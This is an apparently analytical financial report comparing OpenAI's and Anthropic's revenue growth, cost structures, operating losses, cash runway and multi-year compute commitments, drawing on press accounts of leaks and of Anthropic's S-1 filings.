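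With usage-based pricing, revenue can rise quickly without new customers. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900% in September 2026, meaning that existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. A subscriber who uses ChatGPT nine times as much still pays the same fee unless she upgrades.

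Revenue can fall just as quickly. Kahn writes that many of Anthropic's contracts let customers reduce their use, or leave, with little or no notice. ChatGPT subscribers can also cancel at any time, but each one brings in very little revenue. If one of Anthropic's two largest customers had left, the company would have lost about $550 million a year. OpenAI would lose that much if about 2.3 million people canceled a $20-a-month subscription, which is nearly 5% of the 50 million subscribers TechSpot reported. A better competing product could cause either loss, but that many cancellations would probably take longer than one large customer's decision to switch.

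### How fast each company grew in 2025

Anthropic grew faster in proportion to its size, while OpenAI added more dollars. All the comparisons in this table are calculations:

| In billions of dollars | OpenAI | Anthropic | OpenAI as a multiple of Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue in 2024 | 3.7 | about 0.4 | more than 9 |
| Revenue in 2025 | 13.07 | 4.59 | 2.9 |
| Increase | about 9.4 | about 4.2 | 2.2 |
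| 2025 as a multiple of 2024 | 3.5 | about 12 | |

OpenAI's revenue was more than nine times Anthropic's in 2024 and less than three times in 2025, but the difference in dollars grew from about $3.3 billion to $8.5 billion. The change in the ratio turned out to be the better guide to 2026, because a company that keeps growing several times faster than a rival soon adds more revenue in dollars as well.

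Sacra lists Anthropic's 2025 growth as 800%, a ninefold increase. This is probably the growth of its run-rate, which rose from about $1 billion at the end of 2024 to $9 billion a year later. The twelvefold rise compares revenue for two whole years, so the two figures do not conflict.

Gross booking could explain only a little of that rise. If Anthropic had made no sales through cloud companies in 2024, and the companies' cut had reached 10% of its revenue in 2025, its revenue would still have grown almost elevenfold with net booking.

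### What the small starting base explains

The same increase in sales produces a higher growth rate for a company with less revenue. If two companies each add $1 million in sales, the one that started with $100,000 grows elevenfold, while the one that started with $10 million grows by 10%.

Anthropic's growth multiple is high in large part because its 2024 revenue was small. Adding the $4.2 billion that Anthropic gained in 2025 would have multiplied OpenAI's 2024 revenue by only 2.1, while adding OpenAI's $9.4 billion gain would have multiplied Anthropic's by about 24.

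The year-end run-rates also suggest a smaller gap in growth than the annual totals, which rose twelvefold at Anthropic and 3.5-fold at OpenAI. OpenAI's monthly revenue at the end of 2025 was about 1.8 times its average for the year, while Anthropic's was about twice its average. Anthropic was still growing faster, but its twelvefold rise was partly due to its low revenue in 2024.

The small base does not explain Anthropic's growth in the second half of 2025, however. Revenue nearly tripled, from $1.16 billion in the first half of the year to about $3.4 billion in the second. The increase was also larger in dollars than the one before it. Second-half revenue was about $2.3 billion higher than first-half revenue, while the increase from the second half of 2024 to the first half of 2025 cannot have been more than about $1.2 billion, Anthropic's entire revenue for the first half of 2025.

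Coding is the most likely reason for Anthropic's faster growth. Anthropic launched Claude Code, which writes and edits software for programmers, in February 2025, and Sacra credits it with a head start over OpenAI's competing tools. Such a tool may call the model many times to finish one task, so usage-based sales can rise steeply once programmers adopt it. The press accounts of the filing do not split 2025 revenue by product, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

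Comparing the two companies from when they had similar revenue largely removes the effect of the small base. OpenAI's revenue was $3.7 billion in 2024 and 3.5 times as much the next year. Anthropic's was higher to start with, at $4.585 billion in 2025, and grew more than sevenfold to $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Timing may explain part of the difference, since businesses were spending much more on AI in 2026 than in 2025. But OpenAI was selling in the same market in 2026 and grew much more slowly.

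### Amodei's forecast and revenue in 2026

OpenAI's 2025 revenue was almost three times Anthropic's. Even so, in December 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told *Fortune* that his company could pass OpenAI in revenue within a year, and called this "maybe even the most likely world" (quoted in Garfinkle, 2026, *Anthropic confidentially files its S-1 first*).

It came true in the second quarter of 2026:

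| Revenue in 2026, in billions of dollars | OpenAI | Anthropic | Anthropic as a multiple of OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First quarter | about 5.7 | 4.73 | 0.8 |
| Second quarter | 6.7 | 11.56 | 1.7 |
| Third quarter | about 10 | 16.96 | 1.7 |
| First nine months | about 22.4 | 33.24 | 1.5 |

The Anthropic figures come from its amended S-1, as reported by Sacra. OpenAI's are less certain because they were leaked to the press. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) gives the second-quarter figure and notes that it put OpenAI behind Anthropic for the first time. The Information first reported the latest figure, which OpenAI had shared with its investors, in *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*.

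When Dresser wrote her memo in April, OpenAI's first-quarter revenue had been about $1 billion higher than Anthropic's. Anthropic was ahead only on run-rate, which reflected its most recent and best weeks. Anthropic's revenue then more than doubled in the second quarter, and the accounting dispute no longer affected which company was ahead.

Dresser's adjustment, which removes 27% of Anthropic's revenue, would still leave Anthropic with about $8.5 billion for the second quarter and $12.4 billion for the third, both well above OpenAI's figures. For the first nine months, the two companies' revenue would be equal only if gross booking accounted for about a third of Anthropic's.

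OpenAI's growth rate caught up with Anthropic's in the third quarter. Its revenue rose by nearly 50%, while Anthropic's growth slowed from about 144% to 47%, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributes OpenAI's recovery to new models, steep price cuts and more focus on AI agents, which carry out tasks for customers. Anthropic also cut prices, and the cuts and discounts together cost it about $600 million in revenue between the second and third quarters. Its revenue still grew by $5.4 billion in the third quarter, compared with $3.3 billion for OpenAI.

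OpenAI's recovery may already have stalled. Its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Sacra estimates that Anthropic's annualized revenue had reached $80 billion by the end of October.

Neither company has reported its full-year revenue for 2026, but Anthropic's will almost certainly be higher. To finish ahead, OpenAI would need about $10.8 billion more revenue than Anthropic in the fourth quarter. OpenAI's run-rate of $50 billion amounts to about $12.5 billion a quarter, so Anthropic's revenue would have to fall below $1.7 billion, a tenth of its third-quarter revenue.

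## Comparing costs and the loss per dollar of revenue

In 2025 OpenAI spent $2.60 for every dollar of revenue and Anthropic spent $2.76, resulting in operating losses of $1.60 and $1.76 per dollar. Anthropic's total loss was smaller, but it lost slightly more per dollar of revenue. The gap is so small that one unusual expense could reverse it. Compute (the chips, data centers and cloud services used to train and run AI models) was probably the largest cost at both companies. But they classify their costs differently, so outsiders can only estimate how their compute spending compares.

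### OpenAI's costs

OpenAI groups its costs by purpose. Cost of revenue is what it spends on delivering its products, mainly on running finished models. Research and development includes training new models and paying the people who design them. Zitron published the amounts for both years, and the last two columns are calculations:

| In billions of dollars | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 as a multiple of 2024 | 2025 cost per dollar of revenue |
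| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of revenue | 2.65 | 7.50 | 2.8 | $0.57 |
| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 | 2.5 | $1.47 |
| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 | 5.2 | $0.44 |
| General and administrative | 0.91 | 1.57 | 1.7 | $0.12 |
| Total | 12.48 | 34.0 | 2.7 | $2.60 |

Research and development made up 56% of the total and was larger than OpenAI's revenue. Revenue rose 3.5-fold, and sales and marketing was the only expense that grew faster. If it had grown at the same rate as revenue, OpenAI would have spent $1.8 billion less on it in 2025.

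### Anthropic's costs

Compute and infrastructure accounted for $7.33 billion of Anthropic's $12.65 billion in costs in 2025, three times as much as in 2024, according to Dina.

Later filings support the compute figure. Sacra puts compute spending at $4.381 billion for the first nine months of 2025, which leaves $2.95 billion of the full-year figure for the last three. Revenue in those three months was $2.04 billion, or 69 cents per dollar spent on compute. Tully reports the same ratio, 0.69, from the public S-1, where Anthropic calls it "compute efficiency".

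The other $5.32 billion is harder to explain, because no press account breaks it down. It has to cover staff pay, sales and marketing, the cut that cloud companies keep, legal costs and administration. Splitting the year in two shows when these costs rose. The first-half figures come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) and Nolan, and the rest are calculations:

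| 2025, in billions of dollars | First half | Second half |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | 1.16 | 3.42 |
| Compute and infrastructure | 2.33 | 5.00 |
| Other costs | about 0.9 | about 4.4 |
| Operating loss | 2.1 | about 6.0 |
| Compute per dollar of revenue | $2.01 | $1.46 |
| Other costs per dollar of revenue | about $0.80 | about $1.28 |

Anthropic's compute costs fell from $2.51 per dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025 to about $1.45 in the last quarter, according to Parekh (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1, more on “Mo’ Money & Mo’ Problems”*. Anthropic had committed to much of its capacity in advance, so its compute bill did not rise with every new sale. The company gives this as the reason costs fell further relative to revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Zinner (2026) in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*.

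Anthropic's other costs more than quadrupled from the first half of 2025 to the second, using up most of that saving. Its operating loss per dollar of revenue fell only slightly, from about $1.81 to $1.74.

A legal settlement probably explains more than 40% of the rise in other costs. In September 2025 a court gave preliminary approval to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors and publishers whose books it had downloaded from pirate sites. Companies normally record a settlement as soon as they expect to pay it and can estimate the amount, so Anthropic most likely recorded this one in the second half of 2025.

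Anthropic's stock-based pay probably rose as well. Sacra reports that investors valued the company at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and $183 billion in September, and a company records a larger expense for the shares it grants employees when its valuation is higher.

### Why the cost lines do not match

OpenAI's lines show what the money was for, while Anthropic's compute figure shows what the money bought. The same spending can be sorted either way. Suppose an AI company spends $100, of which $60 goes on compute and $40 on staff:

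| | Compute | Staff | Total by purpose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serving customers | $25 | $5 | $30 |
| Research and development | $33 | $17 | $50 |
| Sales and administration | $2 | $18 | $20 |
| Total by kind | $60 | $40 | $100 |

OpenAI's published figures are like the right-hand column, and Anthropic's are like the bottom row. The right-hand column alone isn't enough to work out the $60. Anthropic's $7.33 billion of compute includes training, while OpenAI's $7.5 billion cost of revenue does not, because OpenAI's training costs are in research and development. The two figures are therefore not comparable, although they are almost equal.

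Anthropic may also sort its costs by purpose in its S-1. For the first half of 2026, Kahn reports $2.4 billion for serving customers and $9.7 billion of computing and infrastructure costs for research. These total $12.1 billion, $3.2 billion more than the compute and infrastructure expense EconoTimes took from the same filing, so the $9.7 billion is more likely Anthropic's whole research budget, including salaries.

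If so, about $1.7 billion of that half-year's total costs remains after also subtracting the $3.17 billion that Franzen reported for sales, marketing and partnerships. That is a plausible amount for administration. The same four cost figures for 2025 would allow a direct comparison with OpenAI, but the press has not reported them.

### OpenAI's payments to Microsoft

The nearest thing to a compute figure for OpenAI is what it spent with Microsoft:

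| OpenAI's 2025 costs, in billions of dollars | Total | With Microsoft | Microsoft's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of revenue | 7.50 | 6.05 | 81% |
| Research and development | 19.18 | 10.59 | 55% |
| Sales and marketing | 5.73 | 0.53 | 9% |
| General and administrative | 1.57 | 0.04 | 3% |
| Total | 34.0 | 17.2 | 51% |

Zitron believes the $10.59 billion mostly paid for training, which is a reasonable guess. OpenAI's $17.2 billion total is 2.3 times Anthropic's compute cost. OpenAI spent $1.32 on compute per dollar of revenue, compared with $1.60 for Anthropic.

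The Microsoft figure may overstate compute costs, because OpenAI also pays Microsoft a share of its revenue. Press reports have long put that share at 20%. That would be $2.6 billion if it applied to all of OpenAI's 2025 revenue, leaving $14.6 billion for compute and anything else OpenAI bought from Microsoft.

It is also too low because it omits every other supplier. OpenAI rented capacity from companies such as CoreWeave and Oracle in 2025, but Zitron's excerpt doesn't give the amounts. Those payments would have to be part of the $10 billion of research costs and cost of revenue that did not go to Microsoft, and that sum also had to cover OpenAI's researchers.

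OpenAI would have had to spend about $21 billion on compute to match Anthropic's $1.60 per dollar of revenue. In that case, if the revenue share was $2.6 billion, other suppliers would have received more than $6 billion, leaving less than $4 billion for research staff and everything else in those two lines. That seems low for a company that pays its researchers heavily in shares. OpenAI therefore probably spent somewhat less on compute per dollar of revenue than Anthropic, but this estimate depends on two unknowns.

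The $17.2 billion is an expense, not the amount of cash OpenAI paid during the year. At the end of 2025, the company still owed Microsoft about $3.7 billion.

Cape Fear Advisors pointed out that about half of OpenAI's costs went to one of its investors. There is no public figure for how much of Anthropic's $7.33 billion in 2025 costs went to its investors Amazon and Google.

### Operating loss per dollar of revenue

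Dividing each company's operating loss by its revenue allows for the difference in their size. Anthropic's 2024 revenue was $386 million, according to Parekh, and all the figures here are calculations:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operating loss per dollar of revenue, 2024 | $2.37 | $7.72 |
| Operating loss per dollar of revenue, 2025 | $1.60 | $1.76 |
| Extra loss per extra dollar of revenue, 2024 to 2025 | $1.30 | $1.21 |

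The last row shows the increase in the operating loss divided by the increase in revenue. OpenAI's revenue rose by $9.37 billion and its operating loss by $12.14 billion. Anthropic's revenue rose by $4.2 billion and its operating loss by $5.08 billion, so its loss grew slightly less per dollar of added revenue.

OpenAI's loss grew by $1.30 for each extra dollar of revenue. This is not the loss on each new sale, because most of the additional spending went on research, which a company pays for long before the resulting model earns anything. Revenue growth did not reduce either company's total loss in 2025, because costs at both rose by more than $2 for each extra dollar of revenue.

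Anthropic lost $7.72 per dollar of revenue in 2024, mainly because its revenue was so small that year. At about the same size, OpenAI lost $2.37 per dollar (in 2024) and Anthropic lost $1.76 (in 2025).

The 16-cent gap in 2025 equals about $730 million of Anthropic's costs, half the cost of the book settlement. Without the settlement, Anthropic's loss would fall to about $1.43 per dollar of revenue, below OpenAI's. OpenAI may also have had unusual costs in 2025, such as legal fees for its restructuring, but Zitron's excerpt does not identify any.

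The way Anthropic records cloud sales has the opposite effect. If it booked them net, its revenue would be an estimated 6% to 10% lower, and it would have lost between $1.87 and $1.95 per dollar of revenue. With both adjustments, the loss would be $1.52 to $1.59, nearly the same as OpenAI's $1.60. The ratio is therefore poor evidence that either company was more efficient in 2025.

### Whether OpenAI makes money on serving its models

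The leak started an argument about gross margin, the share of revenue left after subtracting the cost of revenue. OpenAI's gross margin rose from 28% in 2024 to 43% in 2025. Optimists take this as proof that running the models is profitable and that the losses come from building new ones, but Zitron wrote that he was "not sure how this company finds a way" to profitability.

OpenAI's margin improved because each extra dollar of revenue between 2024 and 2025 added only 52 cents to cost of revenue, so new sales were more profitable than old ones. Running its models may cost OpenAI less than the margin suggests. If cost of revenue includes the payments to Microsoft under the revenue-sharing agreement, and those payments came to the full $2.6 billion, the margin without them would be about 63%.

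It could also be misleadingly high, depending on where OpenAI books the cost of serving free users. Only about one in 20 ChatGPT users had a paid subscription. A company can treat the compute that free users consume as a cost of delivering its product, or it can argue that the free version helps win subscribers and put the cost in sales and marketing. Zitron's excerpt does not show which method OpenAI chose.

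The Microsoft figures are evidence that the second method doesn't explain most of the sales and marketing spending, although the fivefold rise in that spending makes the method look possible. Only $527 million of that spending went to Microsoft, which supplied most of the compute in cost of revenue. OpenAI is unlikely to have served its free users mainly from other companies' data centers while serving its subscribers mainly from Microsoft's.

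Moving costs between the lines shows how much depends on the answer:

| Assumption about free users in 2025 | OpenAI's gross margin |
| --- | --- |
| Their full cost is already in cost of revenue | 43% |
| All $527 million of sales and marketing with Microsoft was for serving them | 39% |
| All $5.73 billion of sales and marketing was for serving them | about -1% |

The last row is an extreme case because it leaves OpenAI no money for advertising or sales staff. Even then, the company would have nearly covered the cost of serving everyone. OpenAI could also have counted some of the free users' compute as research and development spending, which would lower the margin further, but nothing in the excerpt suggests it did.

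On the available evidence, OpenAI probably earned more from its customers in 2025 than it spent on running its models, but its business was unprofitable even before research costs. It had $5.57 billion left after cost of revenue and spent $5.73 billion on sales and marketing, which left nothing to pay for administration or developing new models.

No equally reliable gross margin is available for Anthropic. Parekh treats its compute spending as the cost of earning its revenue, but Sacra points out that this spending covers more than serving customers, so it does not establish a gross margin. Kahn reports that the cost of serving customers rose 135% to $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, which implies a cost of about $1 billion and a gross margin of roughly 12% for the first half of 2025.

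That estimate should be treated with caution because definitions vary widely. For mid-2026, Kahn's figures imply a margin of about 85%, whereas Futurum Group put it at roughly 50%, based on projections Anthropic had shown investors. Nobody can say which company's models were more profitable to run in 2025 until Anthropic's cost of revenue for that year is available with a known definition.

### Whether training is a cost that can stop

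Without its $19.18 billion of research and development spending, which includes training, OpenAI's 2025 operating loss would have been $1.74 billion. If sales and marketing spending had also stayed at its 2024 share of revenue, the company would have roughly broken even.

But revenue would soon fall without new models. Sacra notes that many businesses use both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work between them when a new release performs better. A company that stopped training would save money immediately but lose customers to its rivals, probably within months in a market like coding tools. Some training is therefore as necessary to the business as running the models, so a gross margin that excludes training costs cannot show that the business is profitable.

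A better defense of OpenAI's spending is that a company pays to train a model before the model earns anything, so it can report growing losses even if every model earns back its cost. Suppose a company spends $100 on training a model in its first year. In the second year, the model earns $150 more than it costs to run, and the company spends $300 on training a successor. The company reports a $150 loss for the second year, even though the first model made a $50 profit over the two years. Losses can keep growing this way as long as each model costs much more than the last.

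A rough test is to compare what OpenAI had left after cost of revenue in 2025 with its research and development spending in 2024. The $5.57 billion left would have covered 71% of that spending, even before sales and marketing costs. The test is a little harsh because it counts only one year of revenue. Older models can keep earning money after their successors appear, and some of the 2024 research went into products that were still earning money in 2026. Still, timing alone does not explain the 2025 loss.

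Total losses did mount dramatically, as Zitron wrote, but his pessimism goes further than the figures support. The operating loss per dollar of revenue fell by about a third, and research and development spending fell from $2.11 to $1.47 per dollar of revenue. A company partly chooses how much to spend on training, and that spending does not have to rise as it adds customers, unlike the cost of serving them.

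At its 2025 gross margin, OpenAI would have needed about $62 billion in revenue to cover that year's research, marketing and administration costs. Its revenue run-rate had reached about $50 billion by the end of November 2026. This calculation assumes those costs stay at their 2025 level, and OpenAI has shown no sign of holding them there.

Anthropic's results also suggest that a loss of this size need not be permanent. After losing $1.76 per dollar of revenue in 2025, it made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026, although Rijo reports that expensive short-term compute put it back into loss the next quarter. OpenAI would find it harder to move from loss to profit in the same way. Heavier use mostly brings Anthropic more revenue, whereas more questions from ChatGPT's free users raise OpenAI's costs. OpenAI only began testing advertisements that might cover those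 costs in 2026.

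## Comparing cash and long-term computing commitments

OpenAI ended 2025 with roughly $25 billion in cash, and Anthropic with $20.28 billion in cash and short-term investments. At the rate each was losing money that year, OpenAI's cash would have lasted about 14 months and Anthropic's about 30. Both have raised much more since then, but they also plan to spend far more on compute. By November 2026 Anthropic had $900.9 billion of commitments, nearly all for compute, while OpenAI was aiming to spend about $600 billion by 2030. Anthropic's total is larger because it runs to 2045. Through 2030, OpenAI's plans are probably bigger, but less binding.

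### Why companies fail when cash runs out

A company can report losses for years and survive if it has, or can raise, the cash to pay its bills when they fall due.

A profitable company can also run out of cash. A furniture maker might spend $80 on wood and wages in the autumn, then sell the tables for $100 in December to shops that will pay in March. It reports a profit of $20 for the year. But if it has $10 in the bank in January and owes $30 in wages and rent, its creditors can push it into bankruptcy before the shops pay.

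Operating cash flow measures this more directly than profit or loss. It is the cash a company's business brings in minus the cash it uses, excluding fundraising and equipment purchases. The non-cash fair-value charges did not affect it.

No full-year 2025 figure for operating cash flow is circulating for either company. Anthropic's S-1 has to include one, but press accounts of the filing give only the $3.93 billion for the first half of 2026. Franzen notes that Anthropic attributed the improvement partly to the timing of payments from customers and to suppliers, so some of it may not last.

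The nearest figure for OpenAI is a cash loss of about $8 billion, a *Financial Times* estimate relayed in Virtual Uncle's *OpenAI “Lost” $38.5 Billion Last Year*. The estimate leaves out, among other costs, the compute that OpenAI bought with Microsoft credits. OpenAI records a cost when it uses the credits but pays no cash. Once they run out, it has to pay cash for the same compute.

Anthropic probably also used less cash than its $8.06 billion operating loss, because that loss includes pay in shares. Advance payments for compute could have increased its cash use.

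### How long the 2025 cash would have lasted

Dividing each company's cash by its operating loss gives a rough number of months:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cash at the end of 2025 | about $25 billion | $20.28 billion |
| Operating loss in 2025 | $20.92 billion | $8.06 billion |
| Months of cash (calculated) | about 14 | about 30 |

The OpenAI figure comes from Zitron, who wrote that the company had just over $50 billion in assets, almost half of them in cash. The figure may leave out short-term investments, which the Anthropic figure includes, so OpenAI could have had more money available than the table shows.

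The result also depends heavily on the measure of loss. If OpenAI used only $8 billion of cash in 2025, its $25 billion would have lasted about three years at that rate. But Cape Fear Advisors cites projections that OpenAI would use $25 billion to $27 billion in 2026 and $57 billion to $63 billion in 2027, which would have used up its cash within about a year. Anthropic's losses were also growing, and at the pace of the second half of 2025 its cash would have lasted about 20 months instead of 30.

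Both companies raised new money well before their cash would have run out. OpenAI closed a $122 billion funding round in March 2026, almost six times its 2025 operating loss. Anthropic raised $65 billion in late May, and by the end of September it had $146.6 billion available, according to Nolan, including an unused credit line. The estimated months of cash therefore mainly show how much each company depended on investors at the start of 2026, with OpenAI needing new money sooner.

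### Anthropic's $518 billion of commitments

A compute commitment is a contract to pay for computing capacity in future years. Anthropic's draft prospectus listed at least $518 billion of them with six partners. The amounts and terms come from Reuters, as relayed by Almazora:

| Partner | Billions of dollars | Period | How Anthropic can get out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | at least 111.1 | April 2026 to July 2033 | It must pay for any shortfall |
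| Amazon | 110 | May 2026 to April 2036 | Similar terms to Google's |
| Microsoft | 31.4 | November 2026 to May 2033 | Only if Microsoft commits a serious breach and does not fix it |
| Broadcom-related equipment leases | 161.2 | not reported | Only after a default |
| xAI | up to 84.5 | through 2029 | 90 days' notice for most of it |
| AMD | more than 20 | not reported | not reported |

About 80% of Anthropic's $518 billion in computing commitments either cannot be canceled or must be paid regardless of how much computing it uses. This portion almost certainly consists of the Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Broadcom-related commitments, which add up to $413.7 billion, or 80% of the total.

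The figure "at least $518 billion" is slightly misleading because it includes the maximum amount for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. If Anthropic gave xAI notice, the total could fall to as little as $434 billion.

Under the Broadcom-related leases, Anthropic rents equipment rather than buying a cloud service. In one case, which Cape Fear Advisors traced through other companies' filings, a separate financing company bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. The financing company owes about $35 billion, of which Broadcom, a chipmaker, guarantees $29 billion. If Anthropic stopped paying rent, the lenders could seek most of their money from Broadcom.

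Most of these contracts had no effect on the 2025 accounts. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to the Microsoft deal in November 2025 but signed Google's in March 2026 and Amazon's in April.

### How the Google contract works

The Google agreement is a take-or-pay contract, in which the buyer pays for an agreed amount even if it uses less. Anthropic wrote in the draft, "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference."

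Spread evenly over the contract, $111.1 billion is about $15 billion a year. If Anthropic needed only $9 billion of Google's computing one year, it would still pay $15 billion, including $6 billion for capacity it didn't use. This assumes that Google checks spending against the minimum every year. If Google checks only at the end of the contract, Anthropic could make up the shortfall in later years.

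Such a contract also gives a company a reason to cut prices when demand is weak. Anthropic would owe the $6 billion anyway, so serving more customers with the idle capacity would cost it almost nothing extra. It would gain from selling Claude even at very low prices, and competitors such as OpenAI would have to respond.

The obligation depends on the supplier delivering. Sean notes that the cloud companies receive the money only as they deliver capacity, and that Anthropic can cancel any block of computing that Microsoft has not delivered. Microsoft told investors in late October that some of the capacity it rents from others was running late.

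### Why other reports give different totals

Reports on the public filing gave several other totals, partly because reporters added up different contracts and partly because Anthropic kept signing new ones. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) included computing capacity that Anthropic does not expect to start buying until 2028. *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported the highest total, which comes from an amendment of 10 November.

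| Billions of dollars | What the figure covers | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 518 | Six partners in the draft | Dina |
| 475 | Cloud purchases in the public filing | Kahn |
| up to 750 | Those purchases plus deals to lease chips | Kahn |
| 542 to 567 | $417 billion of commitments plus later capacity | Forlini |
| 630 | Seven contracts for services and equipment | Tully |
| 441 | The 70% of the $630 billion that Anthropic cannot cancel | Tully |
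| 125.2 | Rent on one five-year equipment lease, without interest | Franzen |
| 895.4 | All purchase commitments and leases | Rijo |
| 900.9 | The same, eight days later | EconoTimes |

The $441 billion is the closest equivalent to the draft's $413.7 billion of locked-in spending. The locked-in part therefore grew by about $27 billion between the two documents, while the total grew by $112 billion. Much of the increase came from contracts that Anthropic can leave more easily. Its agreements with SpaceX, which now owns xAI, rose from a maximum of $84.5 billion to $120.5 billion.

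Tully's total covers equipment leases, so it most likely already includes the $125.2 billion lease. That lease could also be the main part of the $161.2 billion of Broadcom-related leases in the draft, but press accounts of the filing do not say who owns the equipment.

This lease is separate from the $125 billion to $150 billion that Forlini adds for later capacity, which is an estimate for more of Google's chips between 2028 and 2031. Sean points out that Anthropic leaves that estimate out of its table of obligations. The $417 billion that Forlini reports probably covers contracts Anthropic signed after 31 December 2025, the last day of its 2025 accounts, since the Google and Amazon contracts date from the following spring. Forlini probably misread the sum as a deal signed on that day.

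The jump to $895.4 billion within a week came mostly from counting more contracts. Rijo reports that the October filing had left this total blank. Google's minimum rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion that week, which accounts for very little of the difference.

About $213.8 billion of the new total consists of commitments that Anthropic can terminate or will owe only if certain conditions are met, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). That leaves roughly $682 billion, or 76%, as firm commitments. The total excludes an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion for computing deals without a fixed price.

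### OpenAI's $600 billion plan

Outsiders know OpenAI's commitments only from announcements, press reports and what it has told investors. In February, CGTN (2026) carried a Reuters report that OpenAI was targeting roughly $600 billion in compute spending through 2030. In June, *OpenAI财务数据* (杨, 2026) gave the same amount but described it as a commitment.

"Target" is probably the better word, because the figure has changed so much. In 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company was committed to spending $1.4 trillion on 30 gigawatts of computing capacity. The later figure is less than half that, but it covers spending only through 2030, whereas the $1.4 trillion was the cost of reaching 30 gigawatts, whenever that happened. OpenAI may have reduced its plans, spread them over more years, or both.

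Another forecast puts the cost of training and running OpenAI's models at $665 billion by 2030. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* calls this cash burn, which normally means the cash a company spends beyond what it receives from customers. The figure is almost certainly spending before revenue is subtracted. In November, Fortune (2025) reported an expected cash burn of $115 billion through 2029, and adding $111 billion would bring that to $226 billion, far below $665 billion.

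Sahi, an investing website, lists OpenAI's commitments by partner:

- Microsoft: $250 billion
- Amazon: $38 billion
- AMD: $90 billion
- Broadcom: $350 billion

These add up to $728 billion, more than OpenAI's target for all its compute through 2030. That total excludes the Oracle contract, which press reports in 2025 put at about $300 billion. OpenAI therefore cannot be planning to pay all of this by 2030. It announced the AMD and Broadcom deals in gigawatts, so their dollar amounts are outside estimates. The Microsoft and Amazon deals are for purchases in dollars, so those amounts are probably firmer, but OpenAI has not published the cancellation terms.

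Comparing the companies' computing spending through 2030 is fairer than comparing OpenAI's $600 billion target with all $900.9 billion of Anthropic's commitments, some of which fall later. EconoTimes reports that $451.6 billion of Anthropic's commitments fall before the end of 2030. Adding the roughly $18.8 billion that Anthropic spent on compute in the first nine months of 2026 gives about $470 billion, or 78% of OpenAI's target. The real gap could be smaller, because Anthropic will probably buy more than it has signed for and OpenAI could lower its target.

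### Why the balance sheets look light

OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their computing capacity, so very little of this spending appears on their balance sheets, the lists of what they own and owe. OpenAI had no debt and only $46 million of capital spending in one quarter (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look*). Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by the end of June it had also signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*).

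Under US accounting rules, a company records a lease as a debt only when the lease begins, and normally records a purchase as the supplier delivers. Until then, large commitments appear in the notes to the accounts. Anthropic's notes are public but OpenAI's are not, so OpenAI's lack of recorded debt is weak evidence that it will owe little in future years.

### Fixed payments and customers who can leave

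Anthropic has to pay for much of its compute years ahead, while many of its customers can reduce their use with little or no notice. At the end of June 2026, it had about $10.8 billion of future revenue under contract, according to Kahn. Its commitments for the 12 months after September came to $70.7 billion, more than six times as much.

The payments then get larger. The $451.6 billion due by the end of 2030 averages about $106 billion a year, while Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $68 billion at an annual rate. The company wrote in the S-1 that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments, and that it expects its growth rate to decline.

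A fall in sales would hurt less now than later. If Anthropic's third-quarter revenue had been 30% lower and its costs the same, its operating loss would have been about $5.7 billion instead of $567 million. But $5.0 billion of its compute that quarter was under short-term commitments, and without this compute the loss would have been about $0.7 billion.

Anthropic plans to replace its short-term compute with long-term capacity, which costs significantly less. This should improve its profits if demand keeps growing, but it will remove most of the spending that Anthropic could quickly cut if demand fell. Missing a payment could be especially harmful because, as Franzen reports, a default on one agreement could trigger defaults on others.

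Anthropic has tried to reduce the mismatch by offering businesses lower prices for signing multi-year contracts with minimum spending. Amodei also said in December 2025 that the company plans its capacity around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of its forecasts. He said this before Anthropic signed the Google and Amazon contracts, so it is unclear whether the company was equally cautious in making those commitments.

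OpenAI has a similar problem. Its subscribers can cancel at any time, and its plans relied on revenue of more than $280 billion by 2030, over 20 times its 2025 revenue. In November 2025, the investment bank HSBC projected that OpenAI would still be unprofitable in 2030 and would need at least another $207 billion for compute, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI may have more freedom to cut back than Anthropic, since part of its $600 billion is only a target, but outsiders can't tell how much.

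### Whether compute limits sales

Both companies say that a shortage of compute is holding back their sales, so buying too little is a greater risk than buying too much. Anthropic wrote in its draft prospectus that future demand for advanced AI will be "limited principally by the availability of compute." Amodei has argued that a company without enough capacity would lose customers to its competitors. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, wrote in January 2026 that more compute in earlier years would have brought in customers and revenue faster.

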